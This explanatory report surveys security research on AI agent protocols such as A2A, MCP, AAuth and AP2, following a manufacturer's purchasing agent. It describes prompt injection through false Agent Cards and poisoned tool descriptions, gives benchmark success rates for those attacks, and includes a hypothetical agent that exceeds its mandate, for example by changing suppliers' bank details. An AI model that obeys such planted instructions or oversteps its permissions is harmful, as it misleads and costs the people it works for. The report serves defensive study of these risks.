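The reviewers threw out one duplicate and four candidates that existing rules would prevent, which left 11 weaknesses. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map, none of the nine attacks it proposed passed the same checks. The map therefore seems to matter, but the study can't show how many weaknesses the method missed, because its accuracy scores cover only the candidates the method produced.

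| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills on a card; the rules on which signing keys to trust are incomplete |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another's conversation |
| Doing the task | Updates can continue after access ends; parts of a result lack an integrity check; data can change between a check and its use; callback addresses go unverified |
| Pausing for input or permission | Permission can grow beyond the task; the original requester's identity gets lost; agents can wait for one another in a circle; a pause has no time limit |

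Eight of the 11 could expose confidential information. Lotfi and colleagues consider the shared conversations and the lost identities the most severe.

A2A groups related tasks under a context ID so that an agent can draw on earlier messages. Each task belongs to the client that started it, but A2A doesn't assign an owner to the context. If a rival bicycle-rack maker learned the ID of the manufacturer's conversation with the steel supplier, the rival's agent could start a task there and receive answers based on the manufacturer's prices and approvals. It could also add messages that distort the manufacturer's later orders. The supplier can check ownership, but A2A doesn't require it.

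Identity is lost when agents pass work along a chain, because each agent can identify only the one that called it. If the carrier's agent asks for a login and the request passes up the chain to the manager, no field in the message shows where the request came from. A dishonest agent in the middle could keep the login and reuse it.

The researchers propose tying each context to its creator. For chains, they would use OAuth token exchange to add a signed token that identifies the original requester and every agent in between. They also modeled these two weaknesses and unverified skills mathematically. In each model, the attack got past A2A's existing protections but failed once they added the proposed fix.

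The researchers reported the two most severe findings to A2A's maintainers. The project's Technical Steering Committee replied and is working with them on the specification. The researchers didn't attack any deployed system, so the study shows what A2A permits but not how often anyone exploits it.

### Attacks on a working A2A system

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attacked a running system they had built from the A2A project's sample code. In this system, a host agent passes work to three remote agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance, then added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter, to test how well it would stop the attacks.

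| Attack | What goes wrong | Success | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Agent Card | The host fails to pick out the genuine agent | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Hidden capabilities | An agent does things that its card leaves out | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open tasks | Tasks waiting for an answer use up capacity | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless loops | Agents keep handing the same work around | 100% | 66–73% |
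| Forged requests | An agent fetches a private internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Harmful results | A result carries code that a browser might run | 100% | 91–94% |

The scores of 100% are less serious than they look. Sample code is written to demonstrate a protocol, and a firm running a real service would probably at least limit the number of open tasks. The attack with hidden capabilities counted as a success whenever the system failed to notice it, so any system without suitable monitoring would fail every time. A harmful result counted as a success as soon as it reached the user's program, whether or not a browser ran the code.

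The false-card figure should instead be compared with random guessing. The model had to pick the one genuine card from eleven, so guessing would fail 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. Several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, failed 82% of the time on average, which is only a little better than guessing.

### False Agent Cards

A false Agent Card contains text meant to mislead the agent that reads it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten varieties with three broad purposes: getting the card's agent chosen, misrepresenting its skills, and hiding the deception from automated checks. A bolt supplier's card might include an impressive delivery record that nobody has measured, or an instruction to ignore other suppliers.

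To find out how common such cards are, the researchers checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people reviewed each card and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, contained the instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". This is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft, but the reviewers judged only the cards' text, not what the agents did. The total is small for a protocol with more than 150 supporting organizations, but a public search would miss agents in private registries.

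A separate model with no tools to misuse could screen each card before the agent reads it. The researchers tested nine models in this role. When they inserted attacks into real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unaltered cards. Among the cards they had found online, it caught 25 of the 28 doubtful ones but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, so a purchasing agent that relied on it would turn away almost half of the honest suppliers.

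### Tool poisoning

MCP has a similar problem, because the model chooses tools using descriptions written by whoever runs the server. Tool poisoning means putting misleading text or instructions in those descriptions. For example, a supplier could add an instruction to the description of its `check_stock` tool that the agent must include the manufacturer's budget with every query.

A tool can also become harmful after the manager has approved it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved version and checking any new version before accepting it. It also recommends that the owner monitor the tool's behaviour, because inspecting a version in advance can't prove it safe.

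*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against 12 kinds of attack through tools, in 2,000 cases. The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. Newer models may well do better than the older ones tested here. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted every attack in the CaMeL tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

| Model | Instruction in a tool's description | Request for unneeded information | Tool result posing as the user | Average of all 12 attacks |
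|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 93.8% | 46.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 37.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 fits this pattern poorly. It completed almost as many tasks under attack as DeepSeek-V3.1, but far fewer attacks on it succeeded. It almost never followed instructions in tool results made to look like user messages, but it followed about half of those hidden in tool descriptions. The client puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, next to the developer's instructions, which may be why GPT-5 followed them more often.

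The high scores for unneeded information are less alarming because, in the paper's example, the tool requests the name of the agent's language model, which is worth little to a thief. The same habit would cost the manufacturer money if a quote form had a field for the highest price it would pay.

A filter trained to recognise risky tool use reduced the average attack success rate to 28.7%, but also lowered the share of tasks completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tested 17 kinds of attack on the Claude, OpenAI and Cursor platforms. Each part of the system it covered, including the client and the server, was vulnerable to at least some attacks.

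### Private data passing from MCP to A2A

The purchasing agent reads the manufacturer's records through MCP and writes to suppliers through A2A, so it can disclose information from those records even without an attacker. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, measured this with four current models. In each trial, the agent read an invented customer record through an MCP tool, then either sent a message to a remote A2A agent or stopped. Its standing instructions forbade sending confidential, internal or sensitive content without explicit authorization.

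The record began with a confidential label, a label reading "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", or no label. The rest of its contents stayed the same. Mahapatra counted the trials in which the message repeated any of six values exactly, among them the customer's name, phone number and login token:

| Model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
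| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

An agent that shares a record marked as public is arguably doing what it was told, so 37 of 40 isn't an ordinary leak rate. But the label is only a line of text, and anyone who can edit the record can change it. The models also handled the label differently. Luna sent a message in 39 of its 40 public trials and usually left the private values out. Claude Sonnet 5 included at least one private value whenever it sent a message, and the label mainly affected whether it sent a message.

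The study used only ten records, each four times per label, and its exact matching would miss a paraphrase. In a related experiment, a remote agent falsely claimed that someone had already approved a change. No model tried to make the change in 319 trials. Mahapatra doesn't count this as evidence of resistance, because the models didn't try to make the change in the control trials either.

### Servers left open

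Some of the worst exposures require no skill to exploit. One of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found without authentication exposed more than 5,000 customer records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company that owned the server had meant to keep it internal and hadn't used MCP's option to require a login. The researchers told the company and obtained a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-61510. They don't report that anyone had stolen the data.

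Servers that require a login often have flaws too. Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, and some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. Of those servers, 96.6% had flaws in how they let unfamiliar clients register automatically. MCP's designers recommended automatic registration in early 2025 and reduced it to a fallback that November, but the new specification doesn't fix servers that are already running.

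As well as checking logins, Padilla tested how 414 servers behaved and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. These included common web faults that let outsiders tamper with database queries or reach private network addresses. The wider set of 640 servers offered 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without access controls. Of 464 servers in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review, but many of the missing servers may have been short-lived tests.

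### Which remedies would help

Signing, stronger identity and tighter permissions address different weaknesses, so the findings don't all favour the same view of what to build.

| Weakness | Main cause | Most promising remedy | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without an owner | Specification | Check the caller's permission for each context | Existing standards |
| Identity lost along a chain | Specification | A signed record of delegation | Existing standards and accountability |
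| Unverified skills | Specification | Signed statements from independent testers | A new identity layer |
| Servers without a login | Deployment | OAuth and narrow permissions | Existing standards |
| Poisoned tools and misleading cards | Model | Limits on what the agent can do afterwards | Limits on agents |
| Private data in outgoing messages | Model | Limits on what the agent can send | Limits on agents |

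Signing has the narrowest effect. It shows whether someone altered a card or replaced an approved tool, but a deceptive description can still have a valid signature. Independent testing of skills would make a supplier's claims more credible, though an agent that passes can still misbehave later.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm is possible even when every participant's identity is genuine. In every test, the attacker is a legitimate participant with valid credentials that misuses its ordinary role. For example, a service with no authority over approvals might report that a batch of payments has been approved. The researchers ran 975 such tasks, each paired with a harmless version, on GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3.

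Attacks over A2A involving identity, capabilities, routing and message content achieved their immediate aim 97% to 100% of the time. Between 73% and 92% of those successful attacks also affected the task's outcome. Content attacks, in which a later agent treats a participant's claim as if it had authority, did the most damage, and verifying every signature would not prevent them.

The researchers then added a guard that checks, before other agents use a participant's message, whether the participant has authority for that use. On finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, averaged over A2A and two other protocols, the guard cut the initial success rate of attacks from 86.1% to 53.8%. The share of initially successful attacks that led to harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%, and the agents completed somewhat fewer tasks. This supports limiting what agents can do, but the guard still let many attacks through.

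The same study offers some of the best evidence for detailed delegation records. Liu and colleagues asked a model to identify the agent responsible for each harmful outcome and scored it on both missed culprits and false accusations. The model scored 29.7% with only the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with records that linked each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next. The researchers could collect all of those records because they controlled every agent in the test, whereas the manufacturer would have to get them from twenty suppliers, a carrier and a bank.

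## Can permission given once stay valid for months?

On day 1, the purchasing manager sets a budget and a list of materials, then turns to other work. Over the next 90 days, steel prices change, customers order different racks, and the vendor replaces the model inside the agent. The manager's permission can go out of date even if every signature is valid and nobody attacks the system.

One safeguard is to make permission expire quickly, so the agent has to keep renewing it. Another is to record what the agent is supposed to achieve and judge its requests against that record.

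### Day 1: approving a mission

A mission is the recorded task that a principal has given an agent. In version 11 of AAuth, Hardt has the agent write a proposal and send it to the person server, which represents the manufacturer. Before approving it, the manager can question the agent, rewrite the description or remove tools. The approved mission might be:

```
{
  "agent": "aauth:purchasing-7@agent-vendor.example",
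  "approved_at": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2027-03-01T09:00:00Z",
  "description": "Keep the factory in steel tube and bolts.
     Budget $60,000. Ask before using a new supplier.",
  "approved_tools": [
    { "name": "ReadStock", "description": "Read stock levels" }
  ],
  "approved_resources": [
    "https://steel.example", "https://carrier.example"
  ]
}
```

The person server calculates a hash of this record and includes it in the tokens it issues for the mission. The hash changes if anyone edits a single character of the record. If somebody later raised the budget to $600,000, the record would no longer match the hash in the tokens, so an auditor could tell which version the manager had approved. Suppliers receive the hash without the text, so they don't learn the budget.

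The expiry date is the only firm limit here. The person server must refuse requests under the mission after that date, and no token it issues can last beyond it. AAuth doesn't enforce the list of tools, and the agent may ask to use unlisted suppliers. The budget is only a sentence in the description, so the person server applies it by comparing each request with the description and with a log of the agent's earlier requests, its reasons and the answers. After ten orders of $5,800, an eleventh would take the total over the $60,000 budget, but the server might not detect this unless the agent had reported what it spent.

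AIMS, the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, also has missions but specifies much less about them:

| | AIMS | AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the mission | A user, a system or another agent | The agent proposes it, and its principal approves it through the person server |
| How it leads to access | The agent plans what access it needs, by a method AIMS leaves open, then uses OAuth | The person server judges each request against the mission |
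| What the log contains | Each access decision, with no required link to a mission | The agent's dealings with the person server under that mission |
| When it ends | When the model or the program around it decides the work is finished | When the principal accepts that it is finished, or when it expires or someone withdraws or replaces it |

An AAuth agent that thinks it has finished must send a summary of what it did. If the manager replies with questions instead of accepting, the mission stays open.

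### Why AAuth missions aren't written as rules

Hardt rejects having the manager write the mission in a policy language, a formal notation for rules, even though software could then apply it more reliably. He thinks agents need two kinds of decision. A fixed rule can settle whether an agent may place orders at all, and scopes and ordinary policy software can handle that. Whether it makes sense to buy another four tonnes in January depends on what has already arrived and what the factory is making, and a rule written on day 1 is unlikely to cover that.

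He also points to earlier attempts. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let a program describe the access it wants in detail, but the program and the service must agree on a format for each kind of request, which is manageable for one service but unworkable for thousands. User-Managed Access, another standard, stalled because organizations couldn't agree on what permissions meant outside their own systems. The agent languages of the 1990s had much the same problem with their shared vocabularies.

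AAuth therefore leaves the judgement to a supervisor, who could be the manager or an AI system that applies the firm's policy. The argument is convincing for decisions that need good sense but weaker for budgets. A $60,000 limit is easy to write as a rule, and a bank that enforced it would stop an overspend even if the supervisor had misjudged the request. An AI supervisor would also read reasons written by the agent it was judging, so an invoice that had misled the agent might mislead the supervisor too.

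### The OAuth group's debate

OAuth scopes describe what an agent may do. In 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group has only indirectly addressed whether permission should also depend on the agent's purpose. In May, the group's chair, Rifaat (2026), proposed changing the charter's wording from passing identity and authorization between systems to authorizing agents that work for users. A participant on the mailing list welcomed the change and called authorizing such agents the harder problem. IETF charter text now lists these agents, including those that work across several organizations, under "Complex Delegation".

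The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a meeting on 1 June at which George Fletcher reported finding 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than he could read. He argued that agents need a better way to delegate than the `sub` and `act` fields. Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. Hardt said that OAuth lacked the right foundation, though he saw value in extending it for firms that need only a little more. Pieter Kasselman, the lead author of AIMS, wanted to separate quick fixes for existing systems from replacements that could take nearly a decade. Most of the discussion was about how to sort the drafts, and nobody settled whether a token should depend on the agent's purpose.

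Drafts that build on OAuth mostly cover delegation and consent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions and adds evidence that the user consented. An August draft by Kumar (2026) covers delegation and consent but leaves out policy languages and budgets. According to Flanagan, the working group discussed a new way to tie tokens to keys on 14 September. This would help against token theft but wouldn't show whether the manufacturer still needs steel. Flanagan lists "intent and mission" as a separate function from identity and policy. By that division, the OAuth group has made more progress on identity than on missions.

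### Renewing permission 2,160 times

The agent needs its 2,160 hourly tokens separately for each supplier it stays connected to, and every renewal gives someone a chance to refuse.

Under ordinary OAuth, the supplier's login server can refuse the agent's refresh token, and under AIMS the manufacturer's issuing service can also refuse to renew the agent's own credential. AAuth has no refresh tokens. To renew its access, the agent asks the supplier for a newly signed description of the access it needs, then takes that to the person server. The supplier can refuse if the manufacturer has stopped paying its bills, and the person server can refuse if the manager has ended the mission.

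Hardt recommends renewing a token when less than five minutes remain, because several servers may have to check it in turn. An agent that renewed every 55 minutes would need about 2,356 tokens per supplier. The agent also has to renew its tokens in the right order, because an access token can't outlast the token used to obtain it. If the agent presents a token with 30 seconds left, the access token it gets lasts only 30 seconds.

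Frequent renewal creates more chances for failure. Many OAuth servers replace the refresh token each time the agent uses it. If the replacement is lost in transit, the agent is left with a token that no longer works, and the manager may have to log in again. Kumar proposes a limited way to recover from such a loss.

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation (cancelling a credential before it expires). Short-lived credentials work for this only if someone updates the information the servers check. If the manager cuts the budget in week five and tells only the finance department, the servers will keep renewing the agent's permission on the old terms.

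### Day 20: a request nobody planned for

Day 20 is a Sunday. A customer wants racks for a seaside railway station, and the factory needs galvanized tube, which isn't on the manager's list. Under AAuth, the agent can propose an update to its mission:

1. The agent sends the person server a description of what has changed.
2. The server accepts the update itself or contacts the manager, for example by email or a notification on her phone. Meanwhile, the agent checks back for an answer.
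3. The manager can ask why ordinary tube with a coat of paint wouldn't do. The agent can explain or change its request.
4. If the manager accepts, the server adds the update to the log. The original mission and its hash stay the same, so the agent's existing tokens still work.

This is out-of-band approval, which AIMS also uses: the manager answers through a channel separate from the agent's own window.

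If neither the person server nor the agent can reach the manager, the request fails, and the galvanized tube has to wait. The manager also can't pause an AAuth mission over the Christmas holidays. The person server can't tell an agent that a paused mission has resumed, so the agent would have to keep asking indefinitely. Instead, the manager would have to end the mission and approve a new one in January.

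Updates also make it easy to extend a mission gradually. The manager might accept galvanized tube, then a more expensive supplier, then a budget of $80,000, although she would have refused all three together on day 1. Hardt recommends showing her the original mission and every accepted update whenever the agent asks for another, which should help if she reads them.

### How often should the agent ask?

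Standing authority is permission that stays in force until somebody withdraws it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) illustrates its dangers with a hypothetical purchasing agent that runs on an existing account with broad, long-lived permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, renewed contracts at old prices, and changed suppliers' bank details while tidying up data. The finance system approved the bank changes automatically. Each step needs only a permission that nobody had reason to reconsider. Bradshaw wants each agent to have a named sponsor and a limited mandate.

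If the agent asked the manager about everything, it wouldn't need standing authority, but she might get tired and start agreeing without reading the requests. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a well-behaved agent mostly asks for reasonable things and a careful user would approve most of them too. Better evidence would be how often people approve harmful requests, and whether they do so more often after a long series of harmless ones.

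The Progent tests described earlier come closer. Carelessness did little harm in those tests because fixed rules stopped most attacks without the user's help, and a careful reviewer had few changes to consider. But the tests didn't measure how attentive a real manager would be in the tenth week.

These results favour asking for approval rarely, and only for things that could do real damage. For the bicycle-rack maker, those might be a new supplier, a changed bank account or a larger budget. The agent could renew its access to the steel supplier's price list every hour without asking anyone. It would still have some authority between approvals, but that authority would cover much less.

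### Day 40: narrower permission for a sub-agent

By day 40, the purchasing agent has a pile of invoices and starts a sub-agent to compare them with deliveries. This invoice checker needs to read the steel supplier's records but has no reason to place orders. Under AAuth, it gets its own key and a name such as `aauth:purchasing-7+invoices@agent-vendor.example`, and its agent token identifies the purchasing agent as its parent. It obtains access like this:

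1. The purchasing agent asks the person server for a token that tells the supplier whom the invoice checker is acting for.
2. The invoice checker shows this token to the supplier and receives a signed description of the access it needs.
3. It passes the description back to the purchasing agent, which takes it to the person server.
4. The person server checks that the purchasing agent really is the parent and that the manager's consent covers the request.
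5. The purchasing agent receives an access token tied to the invoice checker's key and hands it over.

The manager doesn't have to approve the invoice checker separately. The checker can't ask the person server for more access or start sub-agents of its own, which prevents a long chain of helpers that nobody approved.

The purchasing agent can give the invoice checker less access than it has, but these steps don't require it to. If a malicious invoice misled the purchasing agent, the agent could request permission for the invoice checker to place orders, and the manager's original consent might cover that. Kumar includes delegation that narrows permission as agents pass it on.

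Strict narrowing doesn't suit every chain, however. To complete an order, the steel supplier's system might ask a payment company to charge the manufacturer's card, which the purchasing agent couldn't do itself. AAuth therefore lets a later service have different powers from an earlier one, and the person server evaluates each request separately. But if the person server wrongly approves a request, a later service could get powers that the manager never meant to grant.

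### Day 60: a new model under the same name

On day 60, the vendor switches the purchasing agent to a newer model. The agent keeps its name and has two months of notes about suppliers and prices. It may still count as the agent the manager approved for some purposes but not for others.

The steel supplier mainly needs to know that the same customer will pay. It is in the same position as if the customer had hired a new purchasing clerk, since the account, debts and order history all carry over. The standards meet this need well. An AAuth identifier stays the same when keys change, and an AIMS identifier stays the same for as long as the workload's identity exists. Under the Workload Authorization Grant, a platform never reassigns one agent's identifier to another.

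The manager expected the agent she approved to behave in a certain way, and a stable name doesn't show that it still will. The required parts of an AAuth mission are the agent's name, the time of approval and the description, so a mission can remain valid after the model changes. A person server may add other fields. If it added the model's version, a new model wouldn't match the approved record, and the firm could require a new mission.

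AIMS might catch the change at the next hourly renewal, because the issuing service can check the agent's software and configuration. But many agents use a model that runs on another company's computers. If that company updates the model without changing its name, the software on the agent's machine stays the same and passes the check.

Memory is even harder to handle, because an agent that has to remember quotes and delivery dates changes its memory every day, and requiring new approval for each change would stop it from working. Yet one false entry, such as a new bank account for the steel supplier, could alter its behaviour more than a new model would. AIMS doesn't list memory among the things to check at renewal, although it lets firms add their own checks.

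A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep its name but review its permission whenever its model changes. The vendor could rerun its tests, and the manufacturer could require approval for large orders until the new model has completed a few successfully. The firm could also keep bank details outside the agent's memory, in a record that the agent can read but not change.

### Day 75: withdrawing permission

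At 10.05 on day 75, the owner of the firm notices that the agent has been buying far more bolts than the factory uses, and withdraws its permission. The agent renewed its hour-long token for the steel supplier at 10.00, so if the supplier relies on expiry alone, the agent can keep ordering until 11.00. At worst, such a token lets an agent keep ordering for an hour after losing permission, and a program can place many orders in that time.

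Under ordinary OAuth, the owner also has to cancel the refresh tokens, or the agent will get new access tokens at 11.00. Each supplier's login server issued its own refresh tokens, so an owner with twenty suppliers may have to cancel them in twenty places.

AIMS recommends live warnings to shorten the delay and points to the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets one service tell others that it has disabled an account or suspects a token was stolen. A supplier that receives a warning must stop accepting the withdrawn permission. But suppliers choose whether to subscribe, and a small steel merchant may never have heard of the framework.

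In AAuth, the owner ends the mission at the person server, which from then on refuses every request that names it. Cancelling the tokens already in use takes several more steps:

1. The person server sends the steel supplier a signed message with the token's number and expiry time.
2. If a separate access server issued the token, the person server notifies that server, which passes the cancellation on to the supplier.
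3. The access server reports back only when it has finished trying, and says which suppliers it couldn't reach.
4. The person server can try those suppliers again later.

The same person server issued the invoice checker's tokens, so it can cancel them too, provided the purchasing agent named the mission when it asked for them. If the owner withdraws only the purchasing agent's permission at one supplier, the invoice checker can't renew its access there, but its current token may still work for up to an hour.

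Some suppliers won't have a way to receive cancellations. For them, the exposure depends on what the agent holds:

| What the agent holds | How long it can still work |
|---|---|
| Signed description of the access it wants | Usually up to 5 minutes |
| Token that identifies the firm or grants access | Up to 1 hour |
| Agent token shown directly to a supplier | Usually up to 24 hours |
| Session from the supplier's own login page | As long as the supplier allows |

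The person server isn't involved in the last two kinds of access, so ending the mission doesn't cut them off. An agent token that opens only a price list can do little harm in 24 hours, but a trade account session that the agent opened through the supplier's own login could last for weeks. The owner would have to ask the supplier to close it. For firms that need to stop access immediately, Hardt recommends using shorter-lived tokens instead of counting on every cancellation to arrive.

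Withdrawing permission doesn't undo orders that suppliers have already accepted. If the agent bought four tonnes of tube at 10.02, it had permission at the time, and the manufacturer probably still owes the steel supplier $5,800.

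## Can a seller tell that an agent's purchase was authorised?

If the manufacturer refuses to pay for something its agent bought, someone has to decide what each party agreed to. Payment companies settle these disputes between shoppers and shops every day, so a disputed charge is a practical test of delegated authority. The steel supplier sends invoices and is paid later, but the new bolt supplier wants a card payment at checkout.

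### Why card payments expect a person

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card may take the money back from the seller. That decision depends largely on whether the cardholder authorized the payment. Online, the usual evidence is that someone entered the card's details and, for riskier purchases, confirmed the payment with a code or a fingerprint.

Card networks sort payments by who starts them. The cardholder starts a customer-initiated payment and is there to confirm it. The seller starts a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription charge, which refers back to an earlier payment that the customer confirmed. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains why an agent's purchase may fit neither category. The agent can't pass checks meant for a person, and if it chose the seller itself, there is no earlier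 payment to refer back to.

Visa's public rules have explicitly covered agents since April 2026. They require identity verification and a payment token issued for the purpose. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public processing rules.

### Approving a basket in person

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses signed records called mandates as evidence of what the buyer approved. According to PayPal, the first version had separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one particular basket.

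Suppose the manager is at her desk when the agent finds the bolts. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs it, which commits the supplier to fulfil the order.
2. The agent asks a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which cards it can use.
3. A trusted screen shows the manager the basket and the payment, and she approves them with a fingerprint. No language model may control this screen.
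4. The software behind the screen signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the basket, so nobody can attach the payment to a different one.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the supplier the token and the Checkout Mandate. The supplier checks that the basket hasn't changed, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandate.
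7. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says that an ordinary checkout page can often replace the mandates when the buyer is present. They are more useful for purchases an agent makes while the buyer is away.

### Approving limits in advance

If the manager wants the agent to buy bolts while she is away, the agent first repeats back what it thinks she wants. She then approves two open mandates on the trusted screen. Shortened, they might be:

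```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [{
    "type": "checkout.line_items",
    "items": [{
      "id": "bolts",
      "acceptable_items": [
        { "id": "M8-40-48", "title": "M8 steel bolt, class 4.8" },
        { "id": "M8-40-88", "title": "M8 steel bolt, class 8.8" }
      ],
      "quantity": 14000
    }]
  }],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "<the agent's public key>" }
}

{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
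  "constraints": [{
    "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD",
    "max": 500000
  }],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "<the agent's public key>" }
}
```

When the agent finds a basket that fits, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them along with the open ones. The supplier checks the goods against the manager's limits, and the credential provider checks the payment. If either can't tell whether the purchase complies, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the basket herself.

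The supplier receives the Checkout Mandate but not the Payment Mandate, so unless it processes its own payments, it doesn't learn that the manager would have paid $5,000.

The limit of `500000` is in cents, or $5,000. One example in the documentation writes a limit as `100.50`, apparently in dollars. A developer who copied that style and wrote `5000.00` could limit the bolt purchase to $50.

Either the manager or the agent's vendor signs an open mandate. If the manager signs, she uses a credential from an outside issuer that the supplier trusts. If the vendor signs, it shows her an approval screen and then uses its own key, so the supplier has to trust the vendor that she approved the mandate.

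Version 0.2 is also poorly suited to a 90-day job. A Payment Mandate can allow monthly payments up to a total budget, but the standard list of permitted items can't cover several baskets. If the factory needs bolts every month, the manager has to approve a new list each time, or someone has to define a new kind of limit.

AP2 isn't an adopted standard. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The alliance announced work on agent payments in April (FIDO Alliance (2026)). Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as initial contributions for members to evaluate and develop.

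### 14,000 bolts of the wrong grade

The racks need class 8.8 bolts. The agent lists both classes in the mandate because both are steel, and the manager approves the list without noticing. The agent then buys 14,000 of the weaker class 4.8 bolts at 35 cents each, for a total of $4,900. The purchase leaves these signed records:

| Record | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The manager, or the vendor for her | She accepted either class of bolt |
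| Open Payment Mandate | The manager, or the vendor for her | She allowed up to $5,000 |
| Basket | The supplier | It offered class 4.8 bolts for $4,900 |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | It chose that basket |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | It approved $4,900 for that basket |
| Checkout receipt | The supplier | It accepted the order |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The payment went through |

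All seven signatures are valid, and the purchase is within both limits. The supplier can prove that the manager consented to those limits. It can't prove that she wanted class 4.8 bolts, because the requirement for class 8.8 is on an engineering drawing that none of these records includes. Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be "valid, but still misaligned with intent."

If the mandate had listed only class 8.8, the supplier's software would have had to reject the basket. But the agent drafts the mandate, so an agent that misread the drawing could list only the wrong class, and the manager would have to spot the mistake in a product code.

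AP2 says that its limits keep the worst financial and logical effects of a bad choice "strictly bounded". They do cap the price at $5,000, but they don't limit the harm that could follow if the factory builds racks with weak bolts and one of them breaks.

The records are more useful when the seller is at fault. If the supplier had signed a basket listing class 8.8 bolts but shipped class 4.8, the manufacturer could prove what it had ordered. AP2 sets out how to verify the records in a dispute but leaves the procedure for resolving the dispute to others.

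### Checkout tokens, card schemes and digital currency

AP2 focuses on what an agent may buy and leaves sellers and other protocols to decide which agents to trust. In that respect, it is closest to the view that limits on an agent's purchases matter more than its identity. The card networks, by contrast, start with the agent's identity.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, hides the buyer's card details from the AI platform. Stripe issues a token that works only for the payment the buyer approved. According to *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, the shop remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. A buyer's card dispute would therefore normally go to the shop.

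Visa vets agents before they can join its scheme and gives each one a key for signing requests to shops, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains. Visa tells developers that a valid signature shows the request comes from "a trustworthy source", which here means an agent Visa has approved.

Mastercard ties a payment token to a particular agent and to limits on where the agent may use it. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes a version for ordinary websites that might suit a small bolt supplier, who wouldn't have to write any new code. The company that delivers the supplier's web pages checks the agent's Web Bot Auth signature, and the agent then enters the token in the usual card fields.

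x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, does without cards. It uses the web's long-neglected code 402, "Payment Required":

1. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a technical data sheet.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address.
3. The agent signs a transfer of digital currency, usually a stablecoin (a token designed to hold the value of a dollar), and repeats the request with the transfer attached.
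4. The seller, or a service it uses, checks the transfer, completes it on a blockchain and sends the data sheet.

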